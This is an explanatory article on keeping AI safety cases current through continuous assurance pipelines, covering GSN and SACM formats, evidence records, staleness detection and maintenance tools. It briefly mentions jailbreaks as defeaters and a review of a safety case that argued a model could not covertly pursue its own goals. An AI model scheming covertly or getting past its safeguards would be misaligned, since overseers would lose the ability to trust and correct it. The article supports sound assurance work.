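# Continuous assurance pipelines and tools for keeping AI safety cases current

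## Safety cases and why they fall out of date

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In industries such as nuclear power, aviation and rail, engineers prepare one for a regulator or other reviewer to examine before a major decision, such as whether to start up a plant. "Assurance case" is the broader term for this kind of argument about any property of a system, such as its security. AI developers have started to write safety cases too, but their systems keep changing after the case is written, a problem that older industries met less often. Continuous assurance is the attempt to keep the safety case current as the system changes, using software that reruns tests, flags evidence that no longer applies and blocks releases that fail.

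*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The change was part of a move away from prescriptive regulation. Regulators set goals, and the companies that built and ran the plants had to show how they met them. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after a fire at King's Cross station in 1987 and a derailment at Clapham in 1988.

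### What a safety case contains

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is a test result, an analysis or some other record that establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rule that bridges what people know or assume and the claim under investigation. Context and assumptions limit where the argument applies. Context defines the terms and the operating conditions. Adelard, which makes safety-case software, defines an assumption as a proposition that the argument relies on but does not support. Many engineers diagram these elements in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a symbol for each kind of element and lines for the links between them.

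Consider a hypothetical coding assistant. It consists of a language model, a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation), a tool that runs code, and a filter that screens the output. Its developer defines a harmful request as one for working malware, such as a program that steals passwords. A much reduced safety case might look like this:

- Top claim: in its released configuration, and with its present users, the assistant complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests.
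- Sub-claim 1: the assistant complies with fewer than 1% of the requests in a fixed test set of 2,000.
- Sub-claim 2: the test set is representative of the harmful requests that users really send.
- Assumption: the grader, here a second language model that judges whether each answer amounts to compliance, judges correctly.
- Evidence for sub-claim 1: the report of a test run in which the assistant complied with 9 of the 2,000 requests, or 0.45%.

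The test report alone shows only that a grader counted nine failures on one occasion. A claim about users also depends on the grader being right and on sub-claim 2, which needs its own evidence, perhaps a sample of real traffic. A safety case states these steps explicitly so that a reviewer can challenge them.

A checklist has a different weakness, which is that someone could tick "ran adversarial tests" and "installed output filter" for an assistant that complied with a third of all harmful requests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines the difference by outcome. A safety case argues that an outcome has been achieved, and it presumes the system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. In the paper's illustrative sketch for a frontier model, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million.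 The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding (the software built around a model) and for a limited amount of extra training. Once the system exceeds those allowances, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

Safety cases are widely used, but it is not settled whether they make systems safer. Habli and colleagues favour the method, but accept that industries adopted it because it looked sensible and that robust evidence of its effect is lacking. They also cite the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which showed how safety case work can become a paperwork exercise. This can easily happen when a safety case still describes last year's version of a system.

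### Finding the damage, then repairing the argument

Maintaining a safety case means finding out what a change affects and then updating the argument. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls these the damage phase and the recovery phase, and uses the links in a GSN diagram to make both systematic.

The damage phase starts when somebody notices a challenge to the safety case and traces it to a particular element, such as a test result or an assumption. Doubt about a piece of evidence spreads to every claim that rests on it, and to the claims above those. Doubt about a piece of context spreads downwards as well as upwards, because claims lower in the diagram inherit the context of the claims above them. These rules deliberately mark everything that the change could affect, and an engineer then decides which marks matter. Kelly and McDermid advise engineers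 to record their reason whenever they decide that a marked element is unaffected, because a wrong decision can hide the rest of the damage.

In the recovery phase, the engineers can weaken the requirement, narrow the context or find new evidence. They work down from the highest damaged claim until they have reconnected the argument to the evidence. A repair can also cause new damage, so if the developer of the coding assistant installs a stricter filter to reduce compliance, the process has to start again for that change.

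Kelly and McDermid describe a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The top timing claim is that the system responds in under 5 seconds. Two separate lines of evidence support it. An analysis of the program code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in physical tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the tool that did the analysis. The reactor system has not changed, but the 2.7-second figure is no longer reliable. The tests still comfortably support the top claim, so the engineers could accept a weaker argument for a while, or save the repair for a later batch of changes. Kelly and McDermid think it most effective to fix the tool and rerun the analysis. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would update the claim that quotes the figure and leave the 5-second claim unchanged. A faulty grader would weaken the coding assistant's safety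 case in the same way, except that this safety case has no second line of evidence.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, both call for an impact analysis after a change, followed by an update to the safety case. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a review by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima of the literature from 2000 to 2020, reports that neither standard gives concrete techniques for doing this and that engineers in industry mostly did it by hand. British railway regulations of 1994 only required the holder of a safety case to revise it "whenever it is appropriate".

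### What changes in an AI system

Manual maintenance is tolerable when changes are rare. Manufacturers freeze aircraft software after certification, so the argument for it can stand until the next design change. Lee and colleagues contrast this with AI systems, which developers go on fine-tuning, retraining and connecting to new tools. In the coding assistant, at least six things can move:

- The weights, which are the numbers that a model learns in training. Further training for some unrelated purpose, such as better Python, may shift how often the model refuses. The developer may not even know that it has happened. Lee and colleagues note that many applications run on another company's model, and that the supplier can update it without notice.
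- The system prompt. Retraining takes planning, whereas anyone with access can edit a prompt in a minute, and a line such as "always return complete, working code" might turn some refusals into answers.
- The tools. If the assistant gains access to the web, it can help an attacker in ways that nobody had in mind when they wrote the 2,000 test requests.
- The filters. The 0.45% figure describes model and filter together. If an engineer loosens the filter because it blocks too many innocent requests, the figure describes a combination that no longer exists.
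- The grader. A new version may count differently, and then the score moves while the assistant stands still.
- The users. When the product opens to a new group or country, people send requests that the test set does not resemble. Sub-claim 1 survives this and sub-claim 2 fails.

A change in users is probably the hardest to notice, because no file changes. In an old example from Kelly and McDermid, a safety argument for trains relies on drivers reacting to a warning buzzer. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers learn to cancel it by reflex, and the argument loses its basis even though the train hasn't changed.

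A safety case has to define the system it covers before anyone can say that the system has changed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a team from Arcadia Impact, City St George's and SaferAI, examines a published Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that the Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. Adding a tool would call for a fresh look at the evidence only if the term covered tools. The reviewers also wanted, with good reason, a statement of what observed behaviour would make the safety case invalid. They pointed out that the case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, including awareness of its own situation, and that the developer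 is working to increase some of these abilities because they make a product more useful.

Rapid change makes safety cases harder to keep current. Traditional assurance assumes that the system and the body of evidence are fairly stable and that people manage each change. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, questions all three assumptions where AI tools help to write the code and to select or summarise the evidence. As a partial remedy, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes linking each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence stays valid. Monitors could then check those assumptions while the system runs.

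### Pipelines and dynamic safety cases

Software engineers have long had a way to cope with frequent change, though for a narrower purpose. In continuous integration, programmers merge small changes into a shared body of code, often several times a day, and a server builds the program and tests it after each merge. In continuous delivery, every version that passes is ready for release, and the last steps in getting it to users are also automated. The whole automated sequence is called a pipeline. MLOps (machine learning operations) applies the same practice to machine learning. New training data or retrained weights, as well as new code, can start the pipeline, and many of the tests produce a score rather than a pass or fail.

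A pipeline of this kind establishes that certain tests passed, but it contains no argument that those tests are enough. A safety case can provide that argument, though it has no means of running the tests. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes work that connects the two, in which monitoring of a running system can trigger new safety evaluations and updates to the evidence behind a certificate. It also covers SMIRK, an automotive system whose developers combined a GSN safety case with a monitor for inputs unlike the model's training data.

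The idea of a safety case that responds to operating data came from aviation. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) set it out in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. It went against the traditional view, summarised in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), that safety arguments should rarely need updating and that updating one after the system had entered service meant it had been invalid from the start.

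A dynamic safety case runs through a cycle of four activities, which Habli's slide deck *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* (based on the 2015 paper) calls identify, monitor, analyse and respond. Engineers identify the weak points of the argument and tie each to something measurable. They monitor those quantities in operation, analyse whether any has crossed its threshold and how that affects confidence in the claims, and respond by changing the system, the argument or both. Rules written in advance govern the response. One of Habli's example rules removes a branch of the argument when air traffic grows denser than the branch assumed. Another gives an engineer an urgent task to inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim drops below a set level. Habli leaves open how to combine confidence across many connected claims, but suggests Bayesian reasoning.

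Part of the reason for updating safety cases is a process that safety engineers call practical drift. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, illustrate it with an aircraft that taxis by itself and may leave the side of the runway no more than once in a million taxi operations. To clear runways faster in good weather, the operator lets the aircraft stray further from the centreline. Nothing bad happens, so the looser limit comes to look safe. Then a second safeguard is relaxed in the same way, and the actual risk rises above the level that the authorities approved. Denney and Pai add that the earlier approach, including their own work, can show which parts of an argument may have failed but not how much the risk has changed. Practical applications were still scarce a decade after the first paper on dynamic safety cases, according to *Towards Dynamic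 Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a study of collaborative robots.

Suppose an engineer adds the line about complete, working code to the coding assistant's system prompt. The pipeline detects the new version and runs a change impact analysis, following the stored links from the prompt to the safety case. It marks the report of 9 failures in 2,000 as stale evidence, meaning evidence from a configuration that has since changed, and marks sub-claim 1 and the top claim as unsupported for now. It then sends the 2,000 requests to the assistant with the new prompt, and the grader judges the answers. The pipeline stores the result in an evidence record, a machine-readable entry that ties the result to the exact model, prompt, filter, test set, grader and date. This time the assistant complies with 31 requests, or 1.55%. The release gate, a rule that stops any version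 that fails set conditions, compares that figure with the 1% limit and the previous version's score, and blocks the release. (A monitor on live traffic could have started the same sequence if it had detected users sending a new kind of request.) The engineer must then restore the old prompt, add a stricter filter and rerun the tests, or ask whoever is accountable for the product to accept a weaker claim.

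## Safety cases stored as structured data

A program can trace an edited prompt to the claims that depend on it only if the links are stored in a machine-readable form. A traditional safety case is a long document. For an air traffic control system, it may run to more than 500 pages and cite 400 other documents. A program can do very little with references written as prose, such as "see the test report in Appendix D".

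In a data model, each claim, assumption or item of evidence is a record, or node, with its own identifier. Each link between nodes has a type, such as "supported by". The labels in the example below follow GSN, which calls a claim a goal and a reference to evidence a solution. As structured text, the coding assistant's safety case could look like this.

```
G1:
  type: goal
  text: In its released configuration, and with its present users,
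        the assistant complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests.
  supportedBy: [G2, G3]
  inContextOf: [C1]
G2:
  type: goal
  text: The assistant complies with fewer than 1% of the 2,000
        requests in the test set.
  supportedBy: [Sn1]
  inContextOf: [A1]
G3:
  type: goal
  text: The test set is representative of the harmful requests
        that users really send.
  undeveloped: true
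C1:
  type: context
  text: A harmful request is one for working malware.
A1:
  type: assumption
  text: The grader judges correctly.
Sn1:
  type: solution
  text: Report of the test run (9 of 2,000)
  file: results/run-041.json
  owner: evaluation team
```

The fields under each identifier are its attributes, and a team can add more, such as a date or a reviewer. "Undeveloped" is GSN's term for a claim that the author has deliberately left without support.

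Because this is plain text, engineers can keep it in the same version-control system as the program code, which stores every past version and shows which lines changed. Suppose an engineer can't get compliance below 1% and changes the limit in G1 to 2%. A reader could miss this in a new edition of a 500-page document. In version control it appears as an altered line with the engineer's name and the date, and the team can require a second person to approve it. Version control would also show if someone deleted the line "undeveloped: true" from G3, a smaller edit that makes an open question look settled.

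### GSN and SACM

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), by a group within Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines GSN. Besides the four types of node in the example, GSN has strategies, which describe how sub-claims support a claim, and justifications, which give the author's reasons for a claim or strategy. Only two kinds of link connect these nodes. A "supported by" link can run from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, or from a strategy to a goal. An "in context of" link attaches context, assumptions and justifications to a goal or strategy. Identifiers must be unique within a module, and no goal may support itself, even indirectly.

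Under the rules, an assumption covers the whole argument beneath the node it is attached to, whereas a justification covers only that node. This matters for maintenance because a program can work out that doubt about the grader affects G2 and its evidence but does not directly affect G3.

SCSC also treats everything beneath a goal as jointly supporting it. This suits the coding assistant, because G1 needs both G2 and G3. It is a poor fit for the nuclear shutdown computer described earlier, where the code analysis and the physical tests separately supported the 5-second limit. A program that read the links literally would mark the limit as unsupported once the analysis failed. GSN has a symbol for "one of these three", but only for reusable argument patterns, and authors normally have to choose one before they deliver the argument.

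Extensions to GSN cover argument patterns, division into modules, separate arguments about confidence, and challenges. The challenge extension lets a reviewer attach a counter-claim or counter-evidence to any node or link, and mark the target as defeated if the challenge succeeds. SCSC warns that people easily challenge sound evidence when they actually object to how the argument uses it. For example, a reviewer who accepts the count of 9 in 2,000 but thinks the requests are out of date should challenge G3 rather than Sn1.

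The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, publishes a more general format, the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM, 2026). SACM specifies which kinds of node and link an assurance case model may contain, and it comes with a file that software can load. The latest formal version is 2.3, from October 2023, and OMG released a beta of version 2.4 in September 2026.

*Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) describes how SACM extends and unifies GSN and other notations. SACM has separate models for arguments, for terminology and for artifacts, meaning the evidence and the work that produced it. While a GSN solution only points to a test report, SACM can also record the report's version, when the test started and ended, who ran it and which technique they used. SACM treats links as assertions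 too, so an author can argue for a link or mark it as refuted.

SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* maps one format to the other and includes program code for the translation.

| GSN | SACM |
|---|---|
| Goal | Claim |
| Assumption | Claim with the status "assumed" |
| Justification | Claim with the status "axiomatic" (needs no further support) |
| Context | Axiomatic claim if it explains something; artifact reference if it points to a document |
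| Solution | Artifact reference |
| Strategy | Reasoning attached to a link |
| "Supported by" | Inference or evidence link, in the opposite direction |
| "In context of" | Context link, in the opposite direction |

A GSN arrow runs from a claim to its support, while a SACM link runs the other way, from premise to conclusion. SCSC wrote the translation for SACM 2.1, and it is incomplete. The code has no rule for challenges, although SACM can represent counter-evidence. According to the text, explanatory context becomes an axiomatic claim, but the code never sets that status. Compliance with SACM also does not guarantee that tools can exchange a complete safety case. OMG's draft text for version 2.3 lists five compliance points, with separate points for arguments and artifacts, so a tool can comply without storing the details of the evidence. A team that moves a safety case between tools should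 compare the imported copy with the original.

### Structure, missing support and broken references

The simplest check is whether the safety case is well formed. A program confirms that it can read the file, that no two nodes share an identifier, that every link joins permitted types of node and that the links form no loops. It would reject a link that made G2 support Sn1, since a solution can't have supporting claims.

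A search for missing support is slightly more useful, since it lists every goal that has nothing beneath it and no "undeveloped" mark. It finds G3 if an engineer deleted the mark without adding evidence. The program should also list the goals that still carry the mark, because a developer might otherwise release the assistant with G3 undeveloped.

The next check is whether the target of every reference exists and has the right type. Isabelle/SACM, the tool that Foster and colleagues built, reports errors while the author types. It flags an inference with no target, a link to a claim that does not exist, and a link to an artifact where SACM requires a claim. It also reports errors in anything that refers to a faulty node. A plain-text version of the coding assistant's safety case would need a similar check on file names, because somebody could move or delete the results file without opening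 the safety case.

These checks need little computation, so a pipeline could run them on every proposed edit. They would mostly catch slips by the author.

### Queries over the argument

In *OntoGSN*, Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025) turned GSN version 3 into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes and relations, often with rules for drawing conclusions from stored facts. They went through the standard sentence by sentence three times, turning definitions into classes and relations, and sentences with words such as "must" or "should" into rules. The resulting ontology has 468 assertions and 58 rules, and it stores a safety case as a graph of three-part statements, such as "G1, supported by, G2".

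Under one rule, an invalid assumption invalidates anything stated in its context. If the evaluation team marked A1 as invalid because the grader had been miscounting, the software would automatically mark G2 as invalid too. Validity doesn't spread automatically, because a sound assumption about the grader doesn't show that the assistant refuses harmful requests.

Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues also wrote a library of queries based on 15 questions that an assurance engineer, a domain expert or an auditor might ask. Their running example is the adversarial robustness of a language model, meaning its resistance to inputs designed to make it misbehave. One question is which goals or strategies the defeater "Jailbreak" affects. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of the argument, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. The query finds every defeater whose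 text contains the word "jailbreak" and follows its "challenges" links to goals and strategies. Another query lists the lowest-level goals in the robustness argument that have no evidence, and a third finds evidence added more than 180 days ago.

Queries can also change the graph. One of the 15 questions is how to attach a defeater to the goal "Attack Resistance" whenever a file with a new adversarial sample appears. For the coding assistant, a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) could save a successful jailbreak and have the top claim marked as in doubt within minutes, instead of waiting for the next edition of a document. An engineer would still have to decide whether one success in, say, 5,000 attempts threatens a claim about a 1% limit.

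Query results depend on the words and fields that people have entered. The jailbreak query would miss a defeater that an engineer had described as a "prompt attack". The 180-day query finds old evidence, which may still be current, and misses recent evidence that has gone stale. A result from yesterday is stale if somebody changed the system prompt this morning, and detecting that requires a tool that tracks the files the result depends on.

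Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues evaluated OntoGSN by using automated reasoners to look for contradictions, testing the rules, expressing the 15 questions as queries, and collecting comments from specialists. They report no trial in which engineers maintained a safety case with and without the tool, and no measurement of a language model's robustness. They acknowledge that OntoGSN doesn't check whether a node's text is grammatical or makes sense.

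### Proving selected steps

A formal proof can establish more than a query can, though usually about a small part of the argument. Foster and colleagues added SACM to Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, so that an argument and its proofs could be kept in the same files. A claim's text can link to a theorem, and Isabelle reports an error if the theorem is missing. It also rechecks the files after an edit, so if a change to the system model breaks a proof, errors appear in the parts of the safety case that cite it.

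Foster and colleagues used Tokeneer as their test case, a system that unlocks the door to a secure area after checking a person's card and, if necessary, a fingerprint. Its specification came with six security requirements, which the original developers had argued for semi-formally. Foster's team built a model with 60 state variables and 38 main operations, and proved three of the requirements: that the latch opens only for someone with valid credentials, that an alarm sounds if the door stays open too long, and that the configuration changes only when an administrator is logged on.

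Foster and colleagues proved the claim about the latch in three steps. They first showed that the system's operations preserve a set of invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state. They then worked backwards from an unlocked latch to find every state that could lead to it. In these states, either an ordinary user has passed the checks and removed the card, or an administrator has chosen the override command with a card present. Finally, they proved that the invariants guarantee valid credentials in each of these states, which required adding invariants missing from the original specification. The original developers had known about this gap but judged that closing it would take a long time and add little assurance.

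One requirement was that the door should unlock automatically only at or near the times when the user may enter. A proof of this could mislead, because the system's internal clock cannot advance during the operation under study in the original formal version, so a condition on time could hold trivially. Foster and colleagues left the requirement unproved. A meaningful proof would also have had to cover the separate operation that advances the clock, which would have taken more work.

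Even a successful proof covers only part of the argument for each requirement. Isabelle can check that the model satisfies the formula, but the argument also depends on the model matching the real system and on the formula capturing what the requirement means in English. Those two normally need human review, and the Tokeneer argument records as an assumption that the formula for the latch matches the English.

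No comparable proof is available for the claim that a large language model refuses 99% of malware requests from real users. A developer of the coding assistant might still prove that no answer reaches a user without passing through the output filter, since that depends on ordinary program code. Formal methods can also test the logic of the argument. Let *t* be the compliance rate on the test set and *u* the rate among real users. G2 says that *t* is below 1%. "Representative" in G3 has no exact meaning, so suppose the engineers define it to mean that *u* exceeds *t* by at most *d* percentage points:

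*u* ≤ *t* + *d*

G1 is the claim that *u* is below 1%. This does not follow from G2 and G3 if *d* is 0.05 or more, because the assistant could comply with 19 of the 2,000 requests, which would make *t* 0.95% and allow *u* to reach 1%. The argument looked reasonable in English, but formalising it exposes this gap. The engineers could tighten G2 to "fewer than 0.6%" and set *d* at 0.4. Then *u* must be below 1%, and the measured 0.45% satisfies the new G2. Only evidence can show whether the rate for real users stays within 0.4 points of the rate on the test set.

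### Well formed but wrong

Suppose the evaluation team cites a file called "Review of user traffic" as evidence for G3. The file exists, its date is recent, the link has the right type and nobody has entered a defeater, so the safety case passes every structural check and query described above. Yet the review might cover only 50 requests from the company's own employees. A program would have to interpret the contents of both the claim and the file to detect that the file does not support the claim.

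Tokeneer contains an error that the checks allow. SACM links run from premise to conclusion, so the link in the latch argument should run from the proved formula to the security requirement. In the code that Foster and colleagues published, it runs the other way, so the stored argument treats the requirement as the premise. Isabelle/SACM accepts the link because both ends are claims. The mistake does not affect the proof of the formula.

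More formal notation would catch some errors of this kind, but the standards leave most of the wording to the author. OMG's SACM standard allows a description to point to a structured expression but doesn't require it. A goal in GSN is just a sentence. SCSC says that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true, and recommends that people review arguments critically while writing, approving and maintaining them.

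### Available tools

A systematic survey in 2018 found 46 tools for assurance cases from the previous 20 years. Nine had too little documentation to assess. The researchers graded the other 37 from A (strong support) to D (none) on six functions: case creation, maintenance, assessment, collaboration, reporting, and integration with other engineering work. They relied on publications and websites and did not try the tools, so poor documentation of a feature could have lowered a tool's grade.

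Of the 37 tools, 32 supported GSN. For maintenance, 51% offered minimal support and 41% offered moderate support, which often meant linking evidence to claims and notifying the user of a change. Only two received the top grade for maintenance, one for rerunning outdated analyses and the other for updating the safety case while the system runs. Support for collaboration was weaker, with 68% of the tools offering none. No tool had strong integration with the rest of the engineering process, so all of them left some manual work. These grades are eight years old, but they give the broadest comparison of the features that continuous assurance needs.

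In 2025, Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues described two graphical tools as widely used: Adelard's ASCE, and AdvoCATE, which Denney and Pai have described. Both are closed-source, and users can't easily see the logic their automated checks apply. Several earlier projects that combined ontologies with safety cases had been abandoned or were not publicly available. OntoGSN is free and open-source, and its makers plan to maintain it alongside new versions of GSN. It can import safety cases from ASCE and export them again, and its text-based notebooks let users add claims and links by filling in a few fields. That makes it a plausible starting point for a team that already works with code, though its makers still call the interface a prototype.

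Isabelle/SACM is also text-based, but it requires more expertise. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on engineering safety-critical systems around their assurance cases, notes that non-experts can find formal methods difficult and would benefit from graphical tools. Foster and colleagues drew the Tokeneer argument in a graphical editor called ACME, then translated it into Isabelle/SACM by hand. They were working on an automatic translation that would also show Isabelle's errors in the diagram.

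## Linking evidence to claims and detecting when it is stale

A well-formed safety case can still cite a test report for a version of the system that no longer exists. To catch this, a developer has to store each result with an evidence record that describes exactly which system was tested, and compare that record with the version about to be released. This comparison is the core of automated change impact analysis.

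### What an evidence record contains

The coding assistant's test run, in which it complied with 9 of 2,000 harmful requests, could have a record like this one.

```
id: run-041
supports: G2
model: sha256 9f2c...e1
prompt: sha256 41d7...0b
configuration: sha256 c08a...77
test_set: malware-requests 3.2, sha256 5be0...c4
grader: judge 1.4, sha256 a913...2f
date: 2026-09-14
result: 9 of 2000 complied
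scope: English, single requests, code tool on, web access off
expires: 2026-12-13
```

The shortened strings after "sha256" are fingerprints, or cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always produces the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, so a fingerprint shows that a file has changed but not how much or whether the change matters.

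- **Model, prompt and configuration.** The configuration covers the output filter, the list of tools, and settings such as how randomly the model picks its words. Separate fingerprints let an engineer see which part changed.
- **Test set.** If someone drops 50 ambiguous requests, the new score is not comparable with the old one, even if the file name stays the same.
- **Grader.** When the grader is a language model, its instructions affect its verdicts too, so the fingerprint has to cover the instructions as well as the weights.
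- **Date.** If the team later finds that the grader was faulty in early September, the date shows which results to doubt.
- **Result.** "9 of 2000" is better than "0.45%", because the uncertainty depends on the number of requests. The team should also keep the assistant's answers, so that a corrected grader can judge them again without a new run.
- **Scope.** This lists the conditions that the result covers. A test in English with web access off is no evidence about requests in Russian with web access on.
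- **Expiry.** After this date the result no longer counts as current, even if every fingerprint still matches.

Embedded systems engineers record scope in a similar way. In *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk*, Jaradat and Bate give the example of a contract guaranteeing that a software task takes at most 10 milliseconds. The guarantee holds only if a specified compiler built the task, a specified chip runs it at 1,000 MHz with its caches off, and nothing interrupts it. If someone switches compilers, the guarantee lapses, even though nobody has shown that the task runs slower.

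A developer who rents a model from another company usually can't fingerprint the weights. The record can hold only the supplier's version name, so the developer relies on the supplier not to change the model under that name. The developer can partly check this by sending a fixed set of requests every day and looking for a shift in the answers.

### Signed records of origin

A record is useful only if people can trust it. Someone under pressure to release could change "31" to "13", or attach a good result to the wrong model.

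Software companies have a similar problem with programs that several parties handle before a customer installs them. They solve it with a signed record of origin, usually called provenance or an attestation. The server that builds a program writes a statement that gives the program's fingerprint and identifies its source code and build process, then signs the statement with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if a single character of the statement has changed. in-toto is a widely used framework for such statements. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets graded requirements for how well the build process must resist tampering.

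The same method works for evaluations. The evaluation server calculates the fingerprints from the files it loaded, runs the test and signs the record. The pipeline then checks the signature and confirms that the fingerprints match those of the version about to be released.

A valid signature shows who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since. The test may still have been a poor one, and anybody who controls the server can sign a false result. Even if the server signs only true results, a team can run a test five times and cite the best score. Preventing that requires a log of every run, with entries that nobody can delete, and reviewers who read it.

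### The staleness algorithm

With records in place, finding stale evidence is mostly a matter of comparing strings and following links.

1. An engineer proposes a change, and the pipeline calculates the fingerprint of every component in the new version.
2. The pipeline compares these with the fingerprints in each evidence record. It marks a record as suspect if any fingerprint differs or the expiry date has passed.
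3. From each suspect record, and from any changed assumption or piece of context, it follows the links and marks the affected claims and evidence, as in Kelly and McDermid's damage phase.
4. The pipeline puts automated tests in a queue to run again. It sends evidence that people produced, such as an expert's report, to its owner for review.
5. When a new result arrives, the pipeline writes a new record, keeps the old one for reference and compares the result with the claim. It removes the mark from a claim once everything beneath it is current and supports it.

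"Suspect" means only that the evidence may no longer apply. The assistant might behave exactly as before.

Suppose the developer has expanded the coding assistant's safety case to five pieces of evidence. The assumption that the grader judges correctly is now a claim, G6, supported by a test. An engineer then adds the line telling the assistant to always return complete, working code, which changes the prompt's fingerprint.

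| Evidence | Claim | Components in the record | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run of 2,000 requests | G2: under 1% compliance on the test set | Model, prompt, configuration, test set, grader | Suspect, run again |
| Red team's report | G4: two weeks of attacks found no reliable jailbreak | Model, prompt, configuration | Suspect, human review |
| Proof about the server code | G5: every answer passes through the filter | Server code | Unmarked |
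| Review of user traffic | G3: the test set is representative | Test set, traffic sample | Unmarked |
| Comparison with human judges on 300 answers | G6: the grader judges correctly | Grader, the 300 answers | Unmarked |

The pipeline marks the first two records as stale, then G2 and G4, then the top claim. It can rerun the 2,000 requests automatically. Repeating the red team's work would take another two weeks, so the owner of the red team's report has to decide whether a line about complete code could have made a new attack possible.

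Leaving the proof unmarked is correct, since the prompt doesn't affect how the server routes answers. The last row is wrong because G6 does depend on the prompt. The comparison between the grader and human judges used answers written under the old prompt, many of them short refusals or code fragments. Under the new prompt the assistant writes whole programs, which the grader may judge less reliably. Nobody entered the link between G6 and the prompt, so the pipeline will accept the grader's count in the new run.

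### Two kinds of error

Change impact analysis can flag evidence that is still good, or miss evidence that is not. Suppose a change leads the pipeline to flag 40 items, and reviewers find that 6 of them are really invalid. Precision, the share of flagged items that deserved it, is 6/40, or 15%. If each review takes half an hour, the team spends 20 hours on the change, 17 of them confirming that nothing was wrong. (Reviewers who get many false alarms may also stop looking carefully.)

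Now suppose that two more items were invalid but had no link to the changed component. Recall, the share of invalid items that the pipeline caught, is then 6/8, or 75%. Missed items are more dangerous than false alarms because they remain in the safety case as current evidence. They are also harder to count, because the team learns precision from its reviews but can estimate recall only by checking items that the pipeline did not flag. It could recheck a random sample of these after each major change, or deliberately alter a component in a test copy and check whether the pipeline flags the right items.

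Poor documentation of dependencies contributes to both errors. Jaradat and Bate point out that engineers who don't understand the impact of a change have to check more than necessary to be safe.

Over-flagging is particularly hard to avoid with language models. In ordinary software, an engineer can often show that a change to the billing code cannot affect the login code. A model's parts are not separated in this way, so any change to the weights should flag every evaluation of that model as possibly stale. This is practical where reruns are automatic and cheap, so precision matters mainly for evidence that takes people's time.

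### What the research tools could do by 2020

The literature review by Cârlan and colleagues, published in 2021, shows how far researchers had got with these errors. Its authors searched conference proceedings by hand, ran keyword searches in six databases and followed citations. They ended up with 65 papers describing 26 approaches to maintaining safety cases, and judged each approach on six criteria:

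- whether it automatically finds the elements that a change affects directly
- whether it automatically follows the effect through the rest of the argument
- whether it avoids false positives
- whether it puts a number on the impact
- whether it offers guidance on updating the safety case
- whether a tool exists.

They also recorded which of ten kinds of change each approach could handle. Three are general and cover deleting, adding or modifying any item the safety case refers to. The other seven are changes to a requirement, the system's architecture, its parameter values, its operating environment, the links between items, the risk assessment and the verification evidence.

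Most of the approaches were pessimistic, flagging more than a change had affected. Fifteen of the 26 found only directly affected elements, so an engineer would have to trace the rest by hand. Three others avoided impact analysis by regenerating the argument. Only two quantified the impact. Nine included no guidance on updating, and seven called for verifying the system again but included no steps for handling a bad result. Several could add new evidence to a safety case but did not assess how it affected the argument. No approach handled changes in assumptions about the operating environment.

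All five approaches in the table below have a tool and can detect directly affected elements. The ratings are those of Cârlan and colleagues.

| Approach | Follows effects through the argument | False positives | Puts a number on impact | Guidance on updating | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCE | No | Yes | No | No | Deletion, modification |
| NOR-STA | No | No | No | Yes | Deletion, addition, modification |
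| MMINT-A | Yes | Yes | No | No | Deletion, modification, risk assessment |
| Checkable Safety Cases | Yes | No | No | Yes | Deletion, addition, architecture, links, risk assessment |
| SANESAM | Yes | No | Yes | No | Architecture |

ASCE and NOR-STA are commercial products, and the others came out of research. ASCE shows how a modified file affects the safety case that refers to it, so it could respond to an edited prompt, but an engineer would have to work out what the edit meant for the higher-level claims. NOR-STA finds missing links and suggests new branches of argument when someone adds a part to the system model. Checkable Safety Cases has the best set of ratings, although the review is inconsistent about what the tool covers. Modified items and requirements are listed only in the review's text, and links and risk assessment only in its table.

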